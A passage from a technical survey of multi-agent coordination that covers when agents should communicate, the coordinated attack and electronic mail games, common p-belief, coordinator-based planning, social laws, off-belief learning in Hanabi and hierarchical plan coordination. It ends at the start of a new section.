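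An order can save even more reasoning than an answer. An agent that hears "Duck!" may do better to obey at once than to work out why. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee suggest that obeying is rational when its expected payoff exceeds that of deciding independently, minus what the agent loses by deliberating. They did not turn this into a procedure, because the agent would have to estimate the value of further thought before doing any.

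The message values were tested in a simulated air-defence task with two batteries. In three small scenarios, between 69 and 84 per cent of 32 students picked the message to which the program gave the highest value. In a fourth, no message had any value, but the students still slightly preferred to send one.

In larger simulations, two batteries with three interceptors each faced seven missiles, and one battery could send a message before each salvo. When both batteries were fully working, messages cut the average damage from 717 to 652 for pairs of programs and from 800 to 710 for pairs of people. The predicted values of the messages were a fair but inexact guide to how much damage they prevented. In one episode, the three messages had a combined predicted value of about 92 and prevented about 92 units of damage. In another, where most of the missiles headed for the same battery, the predicted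 value was 247 and the messages prevented 356 units.

### Predicting how a message will affect its receiver

To choose a message, the sender has to predict its effect, which requires a model of the receiver. *The Utility of Communication in Coordinating Intelligent Agents*, a 1991 paper by Gmytrasiewicz and colleagues, identifies this as the main difficulty in deciding what to communicate. The effect may depend on what the receiver thinks the sender knows and meant. Communication can therefore require the same nested models it was supposed to replace.

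To decide whether to acknowledge a message, an agent may have to model what the sender believes about the channel. Suppose the second vehicle reports that it can see P2, and the first receives the report. The second will drive to P2 only if it expects the first to go to P1. If it thinks its report had less than a 1/6 chance of arriving, it expects the first to go to P2, and either drives to P1 or stays put. The first vehicle can then expect 3, and a reliable acknowledgement would raise this by 2, to 5. If the second vehicle thinks the chance was higher than 1/6, it will go to P2 anyway, and the acknowledgement adds nothing.

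An acknowledgement can even do harm if it might not arrive. When it has a 40 per cent chance of arriving, the first vehicle no longer knows which of two plans the second will follow, and its expected payoff falls from 3 to 2.6. In standard decision theory, information never has negative value to its recipient, who can always ignore it, but a sender cannot ignore a change in the receiver's behaviour. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee conclude that truthful messages can be a bad idea even between cooperating agents if the channel is unreliable enough.

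Their calculations assume that statements of intent are truthful. This is reasonable when both agents want the same outcome, but a purely informative message may not be enough when they don't. Durfee and colleagues consider a version in which P2 is worth 4 to the first vehicle and nothing to the second. The second vehicle then has no reason to go there at a cost of 1, even if it knows about P2. The first vehicle could offer it a payment of 1 or threaten not to visit P1. A threat works only if the second vehicle believes it, so the first has to consider what it would really do if the threat failed.

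Gmytrasiewicz (2020), in *How to Do Things with Words*, adds messages to I-POMDPs. An agent plans what to say the same way it plans any other action, and each message changes the beliefs of both speaker and listener. This framework drops the assumption that agents are honest, but they again need the full nested beliefs to tell when a message is credible.

### Planning for a team that can talk freely

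Agents on a team with a shared reward gain nothing by lying to one another. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) studies how communication affects the difficulty of planning for such a team. At each step in its model, the agents observe, exchange messages and then act. Finding an optimal joint policy is NEXP-complete without messages, as it is for Dec-POMDPs, but PSPACE-complete with free messages, the same as planning for a single agent that sees only part of the state.

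This is because agents lose nothing by sharing every observation when messages are free. They then all hold the same belief, and the planner can treat the team as one agent. The earlier team of two agents with two actions and two observations each, acting for five steps, has 2⁶² joint policies without communication. With full communication it has far more, 4³⁴¹, because it can choose among four joint actions after each of 341 possible joint histories (1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256). But the planner no longer has to search through whole policies. Every agent will know which history has occurred, so the planner can start from the last step and pick the best joint action for each history separately.

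If the agents' combined observations always reveal the full state, free communication reduces the problem further to an ordinary MDP, which a program can solve in polynomial time. These results measure difficulty against the size of the problem description, which can be very large when there are many agents. Researchers also widely believe, but have not proved, that PSPACE-complete problems are easier than NEXP-complete ones.

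Most of the benefit disappears once sending a message carries a penalty. If the penalty always exceeds what a message could gain, the agents stay silent, so the general problem includes the original Dec-POMDP as a special case and is at least as hard. Roth (2007) points out that the general problem remains NEXP-complete. The planner has to decide in advance which histories are worth reporting. Since an agent may want to report any sequence of observations, the number of possible messages also grows exponentially with time.

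### Speaking only when it would change the team's action

A team can avoid this difficulty by deciding what to communicate while it acts. *Reasoning About Joint Beliefs for Execution-Time Communication Decisions* (Roth, Simmons and Veloso, 2005) describes a team that plans as if communication were free, then uses messages sparingly to carry out the plan. Each agent considers only what it has observed, not everything it might have observed.

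Roth's thesis traces this interest to a team of four-legged football robots that had just gained wireless communication. At first every robot broadcast everything it knew. Messages took half a second to arrive on average, and sometimes up to five seconds. The traffic also overloaded the robots, which slowed down and occasionally crashed. The team then cut its broadcasts to two a second and sent the ball's position only when a robot had newly seen it. It won the 2002 championship in its league.

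The algorithm in the thesis works as follows:

1. Before the team acts, compute a policy that gives a joint action for every belief the team could share.
2. Have every agent track the possible joint beliefs. These form a tree with one branch for each combination of observations the team could have made, and each branch has a probability.
3. Find the joint action with the highest expected value over the whole tree.
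4. Each agent then privately removes the branches that contradict its own observations and finds the best joint action again. If switching to that action is worth more than the cost of a message, the agent broadcasts its observations.
5. The other agents remove the same branches from their trees and may respond with observations of their own. When nobody has anything worth adding, each agent carries out its part of the joint action.

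The agents all use the same tree because none of them acts on an observation it has not shared. They always agree on the joint action, so no agent has to predict a partner's choice or its beliefs about the other agents. This is a form of planning on common information.

Roth illustrates the method with a version of the tiger problem. The two agents earn 20 if they both open the door with the treasure, lose 50 if they both open the tiger's door, and lose 100 if they open different doors. They lose 2 each time they both listen, and each agent hears the growl from the correct side 70 per cent of the time. After one round of listening, the tree has four branches. Both agents heard the tiger on the left in one and on the right in another, each with probability 0.29. They disagree in the other two, which have a combined probability of 0.42. Listening again has an expected value of 29.2 over the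 whole tree, compared with 10.1 for opening either door together.

An agent that has heard one growl from the left removes the two branches in which it heard a growl from the right. Listening is still best, so the agent sends no message. If it hears a second growl from the left, opening the right door has a value of 34.2 and listening has a value of 32.8. The agent sends a message if the penalty for doing so is less than the difference, about 1.5. Its partner then opens the right door with it, unless the partner has heard two growls from the right. In that case the partner reports them, and both agents listen again.

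Roth compared this method with a team that shared every observation and a team that communicated at random, slightly more often than this method does. The table gives averages over 20,000 runs. Each run lasted six steps in the tiger problems and ten in the third problem, where two agents have to share a broadcast channel without their messages colliding.

| Problem | When agents speak | Reward | Messages | Observations shared |
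|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger, two agents | Always | 7.14 | 10 | 10 |
| | When it changes the action | 5.31 | 1.77 | 5.13 |
| | At random | −2.18 | 2.31 | 5.12 |
| Tiger, three agents | Always | −3.00 | 15 | 15 |
| | When it changes the action | −4.93 | 1.78 | 5.01 |
| | At random | −7.07 | 2.83 | 6.69 |
| Broadcast channel | Always | 5.23 | 18 | 18 |
| | When it changes the action | 5.23 | 7.62 | 9.46 |
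| | At random | 5.26 | 7.74 | 15.35 |

In the two-agent tiger problem, selective speakers sent less than a fifth as many messages and earned 1.83 less reward. These rewards include no penalty for sending messages. If the agents behaved the same way, selective speakers would earn more with a penalty above about 0.22 per message, which is small compared with the penalty for listening. In the broadcast problem, agents that spoke at random did as well as the others, so that result provides little evidence about the value of choosing when to speak.

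Much of the loss in the tiger problem occurs because each agent considers only its own observations when deciding whether to speak. If both agents hear a growl from the left in the first round, their combined evidence justifies opening the door on the right. But neither agent's evidence is enough on its own, so both stay silent and listen again. Roth's agents also assume that communication will be free from the next step on, which can distort their estimate of what a message is worth now.

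The tree also grows quickly. With four possible joint observations, it has more than a million branches after ten steps without communication. Roth limits its size by keeping a fixed number of samples, as particle filters do when they track nested beliefs. Even so, the thesis describes its algorithms as too computationally demanding for real robots at the time.

A more recent method sends less information. In *Efficient Multiagent Planning via Shared Action Suggestions* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2024), each agent tells the others only which joint action it would recommend. The recipients rule out beliefs that would not have led to that suggestion and use the remaining ones to estimate the team's joint belief. Asmar and Kochenderfer report results close to those of a team that shares all its observations. The method should work less well when many beliefs lead to the same suggestion, because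 the suggestion then rules out few beliefs.

### What happens when messages can get lost

Pynadath and Tambe assume that every message arrives immediately and without error, so its content becomes common knowledge. Roth's agents depend on a similar assumption. If one agent misses a broadcast, their trees no longer match, and the agents may choose conflicting actions without realising it.

Confirmations cannot fully solve this problem. In the coordinated attack problem, two generals camp on opposite hills and will win only if they attack together. Neither will risk attacking alone, and the enemy may capture their messengers. Suppose a plan led both to attack, and n was the smallest number of deliveries it needed. The general who sent the last message doesn't know whether it arrived, so would have attacked even if the enemy had caught the messenger. Since the plan never lets one general attack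 alone, the other would also have attacked without that message. Then n − 1 deliveries would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption. The generals can therefore attack only if they would have done so even if no message had arrived.

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 2000; first presented in 1984) generalizes this result by proving that agents cannot attain common knowledge if communication is not guaranteed. Each delivered message adds a layer of "I know that you know", but common knowledge requires infinitely many layers. Uncertainty about when a message will arrive can cause the same problem, even if delivery is certain.

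### The electronic mail game

The generals insist on certainty, but most agents accept some risk. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) shows that the problem can persist even for agents who do. In a numerical version of the game, two players each choose X or Y. On ordinary days, which have a probability of 0.51, each gets 2 if both choose X. On special days, each gets 2 if both choose Y. A player who chooses Y alone loses 4 on either kind of day. In every other case, a player gets 0.

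Only the first player knows what kind of day it is. On special days, the first player's computer sends a message to the second player's. Each computer automatically confirms every message it receives, including confirmations. The channel loses each message with probability ε, and the exchange continues until it loses one. Each player can see how many messages their own computer has sent, but not whether the last one arrived.

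Consider a player whose last message has brought no confirmation. There are two possible explanations:

- The channel lost the player's message, which has probability ε.
- The message arrived but the channel lost the confirmation, which has probability (1 − ε)ε.

The probability that the player's own message was lost is therefore

ε / (ε + (1 − ε)ε) = 1/(2 − ε).

This is always more than one half, however reliable the channel is. For ε = 0.01, it is about 0.5025.

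The rest of the argument is an induction that starts from ordinary days, when the first player chooses X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* gives the probability of an ordinary day as 0.51 and that of a special day with a lost message as 0.49ε. If the second player receives nothing, the day is therefore almost certainly ordinary, so the second player also chooses X.

Now suppose it is a special day and the first player has sent one message without getting a confirmation. With probability 1/(2 − ε), the second player received nothing and will choose X. Even if the second player would otherwise choose Y, the first player's expected payoff from Y is at most

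(−4 + 2(1 − ε)) / (2 − ε),

which is about −1.02 for ε = 0.01. Choosing X guarantees at least 0, so the first player chooses X. A second player who has received one message and had no confirmation of the reply is in the same position, because the first player probably didn't get the reply and will choose X. The argument applies again after every further message.

In the only equilibrium where the first player chooses X on ordinary days, both players therefore choose X on special days too, however many messages get through. With ε = 0.01, the computers send 100 messages on average. Both players then know it is a special day, know that the other knows, and so on through dozens of layers. They still get nothing, although they could have had 2 each. Rubinstein concludes that players with many layers of knowledge can behave very differently from players with common knowledge.

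### Common belief is often enough

Common knowledge requires certainty at every layer, but agents often need less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* describes several weaker notions for cases where strict common knowledge seems impossible. The most useful here is common p-belief, which Monderer and Samet introduced in 1989. It has the same endless chain of layers as common knowledge, but each layer needs only a probability of p or more instead of certainty. All the agents must consider the fact at least that likely, consider it at least that likely that they all do, and so on.

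Monderer and Samet also gave an equivalent definition that avoids the endless chain. An event is p-evident if everyone gives it a probability of at least p whenever it happens. A fact is common p-belief if some p-evident event has happened, and everyone gives the fact a probability of at least p whenever that event happens. An agent can check these two conditions without building any deeper models. They proved that as p approaches 1, what players can achieve with common p-belief approaches what they can achieve with common knowledge.

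In the electronic mail game, choosing Y on a special day is worthwhile if 2q − 4(1 − q) is at least 0, where q is the probability that the other player also chooses Y. This requires q to be at least 2/3. The automatic confirmations prevent the players from reaching that threshold. Whichever message they decide to rely on, a sender who hears nothing back believes it arrived with probability only (1 − ε)/(2 − ε), which is about 0.4975 when ε, the chance that a message is lost, is 0.01. It can therefore never be common p-belief that the day is special for any p above one half.

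Switching off the confirmations solves the problem. Suppose the first player's computer sends one message on special days and the second player's computer never replies. On a special day, the first player is 99 per cent sure that the message arrived. If it did, the second player is certain that the day is special, and the players have common 0.99-belief that it is. The first player can then choose Y on special days, with an expected payoff of 2 × 0.99 − 4 × 0.01 = 1.94, and the second can choose Y whenever a message arrives.

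More confirmations make this less likely to work. If the computers stop after a known maximum of ten messages, the players can both choose Y only when all ten arrive, which happens about 90 per cent of the time. Instead of asking for confirmation, the first player could send three copies of the message. If losses are independent, all three are lost only once in a million attempts. This allows coordination even when acting alone would be much worse, but it fails if a single fault can block every copy.

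The paradox also depends on each player maximizing their own payoff. Suppose instead that the players are a team maximizing the sum of their payoffs, as in a Dec-POMDP, so they get 4 if both choose Y on a special day and −4 if only one does. They agree that the first will choose Y on every special day and the second will choose Y after receiving any message. If the first player gets no confirmation, choosing Y has an expected payoff of −0.02, because the second may not have received the message, but choosing X has an expected payoff of −1.99, because the second may have received it and be about to choose Y. The first player should therefore stick to the plan, which earns the team an average of 3.92 on special days. So a team can coordinate over the same unreliable channel, even when it carries confirmations.

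### Do agents need common knowledge at all?

The strongest case for common knowledge comes from actions that must be simultaneous. Halpern and Moses show that when agents perform such an action, it becomes common knowledge that they are doing so, which means that agents who cannot attain common knowledge cannot guarantee that they will act simultaneously. But many tasks do not need this guarantee. The two robots do not have to reach their sites at the same time, and most teams can tolerate an occasional failure.

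Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee doubt that agents are ever justified in assuming common knowledge, and they end the nested models where an agent's information runs out. Ending the nesting early can even help players in the electronic mail game. Suppose a naive player chooses Y on learning that the day is special. A player who best responds to the naive player needs at most one confirmation before choosing Y, and each further layer of reasoning adds at most one more. Players who reason three layers deep would therefore need at most three. But this depends on how the naive player is assumed to choose. If a naive player chose X or Y at random, choosing Y would have an expected payoff of −1 on a special day, and players at every depth would choose X.

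Pynadath and Tambe take a similarly practical view. Some theories of teamwork require members to establish mutual belief at key moments, such as when a goal has become impossible. In Pynadath and Tambe's model, mutual belief is valuable only if it leads to better decisions. When they tested STEAM, a teamwork program that follows such a theory but also weighs the benefits and drawbacks of messages, it tended to communicate too much in a wide range of settings. But their test used perfectly reliable messages, so it measured whether mutual belief was worth the communication it required, not whether the team could attain it.

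### Language models that talk or infer

Two experiments from 2026 offer evidence on whether language-model agents should exchange information or predict what their partners will do. In Szlatincsán and colleagues' household tasks, predicting a partner's next action lowered the success rate of the two strongest models, while automatically sharing the locations of objects made little difference. The agents did not choose what to share, and they never exchanged plans, which might have been more useful than locations.

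Mu and colleagues' two-option game shows where a message could help most. Two agents that estimated each other's depth in the same way scored nothing in 15 rounds. If one had announced its choice at the start and the other had believed it, they could have scored the full 75 points. An agent at depth 2 had to predict its partner's move before each of its own, making 15 predictions per game. The experiment did not allow messages, so it did not test whether language models would use them this well.

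Messages take more processing in larger groups. If each of n agents broadcasts one message per step, the group must process n(n − 1) incoming messages, which is 2 for a pair and 90 for ten agents. At 200 tokens per message, ten agents would together read 18,000 tokens per step before reasoning about the task. Predicting every partner separately doesn't avoid this growth, because it also requires n(n − 1) predictions. Agents that speak only when a message would change the group's action, as Roth's do, would have far fewer messages to read.

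## Acting on shared information and agreed conventions

Roth's agents cannot act on a private observation until they have broadcast it. But an agent can act on private observations without broadcasting them if everyone knows the rule it follows when doing so.

Suppose the two robots choosing between sites A and B are now a team and want the highest total payoff. The total is 7 if they split up, 2 if both go to A and 0 if both go to B. Each robot's battery is full or low, and only that robot knows which. A robot with a low battery that sets out for B breaks down on the way, which takes 10 off the team's total and leaves the other robot alone at its site. Both robots hear the weather report. Each battery is low with probability 0.2 on warm days and 0.7 on cold days.

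### An imaginary coordinator

Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, avoid nested beliefs by imagining a coordinator that knows only what all the agents know. In the example, the coordinator hears the weather report but cannot see either battery. It gives each robot a prescription, a rule that turns the robot's private observation into an action. A robot has four possible rules: always go to A, always go to B, go to B only with a full battery, or go to B only with a low one. The table gives the team's expected payoff for the best combinations.

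| Rules | Warm day | Cold day |
|---|---|---|
| Both always go to A | 2 | 2 |
| One always goes to A, the other goes to B only with a full battery | 6 | 3.5 |
| Both go to B only with a full battery | 2.32 | 3.92 |

On a cold day, the coordinator tells each robot to go to B only if its battery is full. The first robot then knows that the second will go to A with probability 0.7. It doesn't need to know what the second believes about it, because the second robot's rule depends only on its own battery.

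Planning this way gives the team the same best payoff as the original problem. For any given weather report, a pair of policies reduces to a pair of rules from battery to site, which the coordinator could have chosen. Conversely, the team needs no real coordinator, because both robots have heard the report and each can work out the coordinator's choice.

The search is also shorter. Nayyar and colleagues calculate that, in a problem of this size, each agent's policy must cover four combinations of public and private information. Each agent therefore has 16 possible policies, and the team has 256 pairs to compare. The coordinator can treat the two public reports separately, so it compares only 16 pairs of rules for each, or 32 in total.

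When agents make decisions over time, the coordinator's problem is a POMDP. The hidden state is the state of the world plus everything the agents know privately. Each of the coordinator's actions is a set of rules, and its observations are whatever the agents newly share. It keeps one belief about the hidden state, which replaces all the nested ones. For example, if each robot sees where the other went on a cold day, both know that a robot at A has a low battery. For this to work, the agents must agree in advance on what they will share and remember everything they have shared.

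### Too many rules

A rule has to give an action for everything an agent might privately know, so the number of possible rules can be enormous. In the earlier example, two agents each have two actions and two possible observations. If they share nothing, each agent has 16 possible histories of observations at the fifth step, which gives 2¹⁶ = 65,536 rules per agent and about 4.3 billion pairs of rules. At the tenth step, each agent has about 10¹⁵⁴ rules.

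If the agents share every observation and action one step later, only the latest observation is private and each agent has just four rules at every step, but the shared history grows. Liu and Zhang (2023), in *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing*, prove that agents that forget nothing cannot avoid this trade-off. The number of possible shared histories at step h, multiplied by the number of possible combinations of private ones, is at least (OA)^(h−1), where O and A are the numbers of joint observations and joint actions. For this team, the bound is about 69 billion at the tenth step.

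Agents can sometimes forget details without making worse decisions. For example, an agent alone in the tiger problem can remember the number of growls it has heard from the right minus the number from the left, instead of the full sequence. Ten growls have 1,024 possible sequences but only 11 possible differences.

Kao and Subramanian (2021), in *Common Information based Approximate State Representations in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, bound the loss when the compression is only approximate. The value computed with compressed information falls below the optimal value by at most

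(k(k + 1)/2)(ε_p + TRδ_p) + (k + 1)(ε_c + ε_p) + kTRδ_c,

where T is the length of the plan, k is the number of steps left after the current one, and R is the largest reward at one step. The ε terms limit the errors that compression causes in predicted rewards, and the δ terms limit the errors in predicted observations. The subscript p stands for private information and c for common (shared) information.

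Compressing private information is potentially more harmful than compressing shared information because it restricts the rules an agent can follow, forcing it to act the same way after any two histories that the compression merges. Each restricted step can lower the value by an amount that grows linearly with the time remaining, so the total loss can grow quadratically with the number of steps. Compressing shared information adds only a linear term.

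For a ten-step plan with rewards between 0 and 1 and all four errors equal to 0.01, the bound at the first step is 6.05. Private compression accounts for 5.05 of this and shared compression for 1. A ten-step plan can lose at most 10, so the bound is informative, but only barely. For a 20-step plan, the bound rises to 44.1, which exceeds the maximum possible loss of 20.

The bound also compares two calculated values. A bound on what the team loses in practice would have to allow for any amount by which the compressed plan's calculated value exceeds its actual value.

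### When sharing makes planning easier

Kao and Subramanian's error limits must hold for every possible history. Liu and Zhang require only that errors are small on average, so the planner can make larger mistakes about histories that rarely occur. This lets it keep only recent shared information.

They prove that the time to find an approximate equilibrium is then quasi-polynomial, which means that the exponent grows only logarithmically with the size of the problem. The result has two main conditions:

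- The agents' combined observations must be informative. If two beliefs about the state differ by some amount, the observations they predict must differ by at least a fraction γ of that amount. A sensor that shows the true state with probability γ, and a random state otherwise, satisfies this.
- The agents must share information in one of five ways. For example, they may share everything immediately, or share all observations and actions one step later.

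With only one of these conditions, finding an approximate equilibrium is PSPACE-hard, even for a team with a shared reward.

In all five arrangements, the shared information implies the same things about the world and the agents' private information whatever policies the agents have been following. This would not be true of the robots if they saw each other's destinations but never reported their battery levels. Under one rule, a robot at A on a cold day has a low battery, but if its rule is always to go to A, its destination reveals nothing about its battery.

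The agents can also learn such policies without knowing the probabilities in advance. The time and the number of samples grow as

(AO)^(Cγ⁻⁴ log(SHO/(γε))),

where S is the number of states, H is the number of steps, ε is the tolerated error, and C is a constant. This describes how difficulty grows and says little about small problems. For the two-agent team with two states, ten steps, γ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the expression exceeds 10¹⁴⁰ even if C is 1. Halving γ multiplies the exponent by more than 16.

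An equilibrium can also be a poor plan. If two agents earn 10 when both choose X, 1 when both choose Y, and nothing otherwise, both choosing Y is an equilibrium. To find the team's best plan, the coordinator must choose all the agents' rules together, and Liu and Zhang prove that even a single such choice is NP-hard with two agents. The choice is tractable under extra conditions, for example when only one agent at a time affects the state and each agent's action contributes separately to the reward. It is also tractable if the agents' private information is nested, so that each agent knows everything the one below it knows.

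### Breaking ties

On a warm day, the coordinator has two equally good solutions, because either robot can be the one that always goes to A. If each robot works out the solution separately and assigns that role to the other, both go to B whenever their batteries are full, and the team's expected value is then 2.32 instead of 6. Imagining a coordinator removes the nested beliefs only if every agent imagines it making the same choice.

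In *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes*, Boutilier considers this kind of problem for teams whose members have the same payoffs, and discusses solving it through imposed conventions and learning. A simple convention ranks the robots and their rules. Among equally good solutions, the robots choose the one that gives the highest-ranked robot its highest-ranked rule. If the first robot ranks highest and "always go to A" is the highest-ranked rule, the first robot always goes to A on warm days.

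This takes no messages and almost no computation, but the robots must use the same rankings and find the same set of best solutions. If a rounding error makes one solution score slightly higher in the second robot's calculation, that robot may not detect the tie.

Without a convention, agents can try options at random until they coordinate, then repeat what worked. Boutilier's *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems* includes the state of the coordination mechanism in the planning problem, so agents can decide whether a coordination problem is worth facing. Suppose the robots earn 6 a day if they split up and 2 if they don't, and each tosses a coin until they succeed. They could instead do a safe job that earns 5 a day. With one day left, tossing coins earns 4 on average, so they should take the safe job. With four days left, trying to split up earns 20.5 on average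 and the safe job earns 20, because one success lets them earn 6 on every later day.

### Laws for traffic

A tie-breaking convention settles a single choice between good plans, while a social law forbids certain actions and leaves agents free to plan within those limits. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, give the example of robots that keep to the right of a path. The robots never meet head-on, and none has to predict which side another will choose. The law is a compromise between having one programmer control every robot and having separate programmers whose robots must negotiate at every encounter.

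They work this out for robots on an n × n grid that receive new destinations at random times. The simplest law requires every robot to keep moving along one fixed loop that passes through every square. The robots never collide, even if they cannot see one another, and each reaches its destination within about n² steps. On a 100 × 100 grid, however, a robot that needs to return to the square it just left must travel almost 10,000 steps.

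A better law requires robots to detect others one square away. It places a network of one-way roads over the grid, with neighbouring roads running in opposite directions. At junctions, the first robot to arrive goes first, and robots on columns have priority if two arrive together. Inside the blocks between roads, robots follow a fixed route and wait at set points. If there are few robots for the size of the grid, a trip that would take a lone robot t steps takes at most about t + 2n, so a trip of n steps takes at most about three times as long. Another law allows for almost as many robots as there are rows. It guarantees that every trip finishes within 4n steps, or 400 on the 100 × 100 grid, and the robots again don't need to see one another.

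In the general model, a law lists conditions under which each action is forbidden. A law is useful if every agent can always find a plan to get from any important state to any other, whatever lawful actions the other agents take. A stricter law makes other agents more predictable but leaves each agent fewer actions to choose from.

Shoham and Tennenholtz show that finding a useful law is NP-complete in general, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. They also identify conditions under which polynomial-time algorithms exist. A designer needs to find the law only once, so a slow search may be acceptable. When several laws are useful, *Minimal Social Laws* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 1998) proposes choosing one that constrains the agents as little as possible, so that they can adapt more easily if their abilities or goals change.

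### Taking a partner's moves at face value

Agents that train together often develop conventions that nobody designed. Researchers study this in the card game Hanabi. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed the game as a test of reasoning about others' beliefs and intentions. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards and can see only the partner's. The pair must play cards of each colour in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of a limited number of hints to point out all the partner's cards of one colour or number.

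A hint that a card is green truthfully gives its color, but a pair of agents may also have learned to give this hint only when the card is safe to play. In self-play, where agents train only with copies of themselves, such learned meanings can vary between training runs. When they do, agents from separate runs misread each other.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, train agents to ignore these hidden meanings. The agent interprets its partner's past moves as if a fixed policy π₀ had chosen them, while expecting everyone to follow the new policy π₁ from now on. The value of a history h is therefore

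V(h) = Σ P(s | h, π₀) V(s, π₁),

where the sum runs over everything s that might have happened so far. If π₀ is random, a partner's choice of move reveals nothing about its private information. Only the facts that the move discloses count, such as the colour of a card.

In Hanabi, one neural network learns to predict the player's own hand, assuming that past moves came from π₀. At each turn, the training program samples a hand from these predictions, simulates the partner's reply under π₁, and trains the agent on the result.

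A small game shows how this differs from level-k reasoning. Alice can see whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a light, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game and take 1 point. Bob can decline to guess and take 0.5 points. Agents trained by self-play used the light as a code. When agents from different training runs played together, their codes matched about half the time and they scored 10. Otherwise, they scored −10.

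An off-belief agent in Bob's place learns nothing from the light, because a random Alice would be equally likely to switch it on for either pet. But the agent guesses correctly once it sees the pet, so Alice removes the barrier and they earn 5. In level-k reasoning, a level-1 Alice expects Bob to act randomly even after he sees the pet, so she ends the game for a reward of 1.

Hu and colleagues prove that, for a given π₀ and a fixed amount of randomness in the agent's choices, the method has only one solution. Agents trained separately should therefore be compatible, apart from errors in training. The proof requires players to take turns. If they act simultaneously, the designer has to impose an imaginary turn order, which can serve as a tie-breaking convention. In the original two-site game, the robot placed second assumes the first acts at random and goes to A. The robot placed first expects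 this and goes to B.

Repeating the method with π₁ in place of π₀ produces a second level, which treats past moves as those of a sensible partner and can infer something from them. The table gives average Hanabi scores with four kinds of partner. The colour-hinting agent and the imitator of human players took no part in training the others.

| Agent | Itself | Same method, separate run | Colour-hinting agent | Imitator of human players |
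|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play (SAD) | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Level-k | 16.97 | 17.17 | 12.36 | 13.03 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

SAD is an older agent with a different network, so its scores are not directly comparable. Other-play is a training method that prevents conventions based on arbitrary labels, such as treating red differently from blue, but allows other conventions.

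The first off-belief level scores 3.2 points lower than other-play with a familiar partner, but 5 points higher with the imitator of human players. By the fourth level, the loss has almost disappeared and the gain has grown to 8.2 points. The higher levels therefore recover most of the benefit of conventions while agents from separate runs stay compatible. This is strong evidence for two-player Hanabi, although the imitator learned from records of human games and may not adapt as a person would.

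*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) trains a network to predict hidden Hanabi cards one at a time, as Hu and colleagues' network does, and *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) cites off-belief learning. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their agents, unlike people, do not adapt to a partner or form new conventions during a game. The agents of Ni and colleagues (2026) and Mu and colleagues (2026) do adapt. However, their Overcooked results cannot be compared with Hanabi scores, so they do not show whether adapting works better than off-belief learning.

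### When one agent breaks the convention

Some conventions need no enforcement. Suppose the two robots go back to maximising their own payoffs and agree that the first goes to A and the second to B. The second should keep to the agreement as long as the first goes to A with probability above 2/3, so the convention can hold even if the first robot ignores it almost a third of the time.

Other rules depend on agents obeying them. A robot in a hurry may gain by ignoring the order of arrival at a junction if it expects the others to stop. Tennenholtz (1998) points out in *stable social laws* that the theory of artificial social systems assumes agents obey, though some laws may be irrational to follow when each agent has a different designer. An accidental violation can be just as harmful. If a robot breaks down on the fixed loop through the grid, the robots behind it cannot see it and will run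 into it.

A broken rule can also mislead agents that plan from shared information. Suppose the robots can see each other's destinations, and on a cold day one with a full battery goes to A against its instructions. Its partner will conclude that the battery is low and may plan the next trip accordingly. The harm from breaking a rule depends on the situation. If the second robot always goes to A, whatever its battery, the team's expected payoff falls from 3.92 to 3.5 on a cold day but from 6 to 2 on a warm one.

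First-level off-belief agents avoid reading false meanings into a partner's moves, but they also miss meanings the partner intends. Hu and colleagues paired them with an agent trained by other-play that used hints about numbers to tell its partner which card to play. The first-level agents took these hints literally and averaged 10.83 points. Other agents trained by other-play had mostly learned the same convention and averaged 22.81.

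## Coordinating at the level of abstract plans

A delivery robot's plan for a morning may have hundreds of steps, and any of them could get in another robot's way. Ten robots form 45 pairs, so if each plan has 100 steps, comparing every step with every step of the other robots' plans takes 45 × 100 × 100 = 450,000 comparisons. The robots could instead start by comparing coarse descriptions, such as which part of the building each will be in. If only one pair overlaps, they need 45 coarse comparisons and 10,000 detailed ones. Like other messages about intentions, these descriptions also replace nested models.

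### Searching a hierarchy of behaviours

*Coordination as distributed search in a hierarchical behavior space* (Durfee and Montgomery, 1991) treats coordination as a search through descriptions of what agents will do, at several levels of detail. For example, a robot could describe a trip by region and hour at the top level, and by room and minute further down. Durfee and Montgomery tested the approach on delivery agents that did not know in advance which other agents they might run into.

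Durfee, in *Distributed Problem Solving and Planning*, sets out the procedure:

1. The agents exchange descriptions of their plans at the most abstract level.
2. They set aside every plan that cannot conflict with another. If no plans are left, they have finished.
3. They decide whether to resolve the remaining conflicts at this level or a deeper one. To go deeper, they exchange the next level of detail for the conflicting plans only, and return to step 2.
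4. To resolve conflicts at the current level, the agents rank themselves. The top agent sends its plan to the others, which change theirs to fit. The next agent then does the same, and so on down the ranking. An agent that changes its plan also checks the change against the plans of agents that have already had their turn.

The procedure always ends if there are finitely many levels and the agents cannot keep cycling through the same plans. The hard part is the decision in step 3. Resolving a conflict early saves search and messages, but it can restrict the agents more than necessary. For example, two robots that will be in the north wing during the same hour might agree to go there one after the other, even though they would never have met.

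The coarse descriptions must also cover all the details. A region contains every room in it, so robots in different regions cannot collide. A description such as "deliver the post" leaves out which doors and lifts the robot will use, so robots with different tasks could still collide.

### How much search abstraction can save

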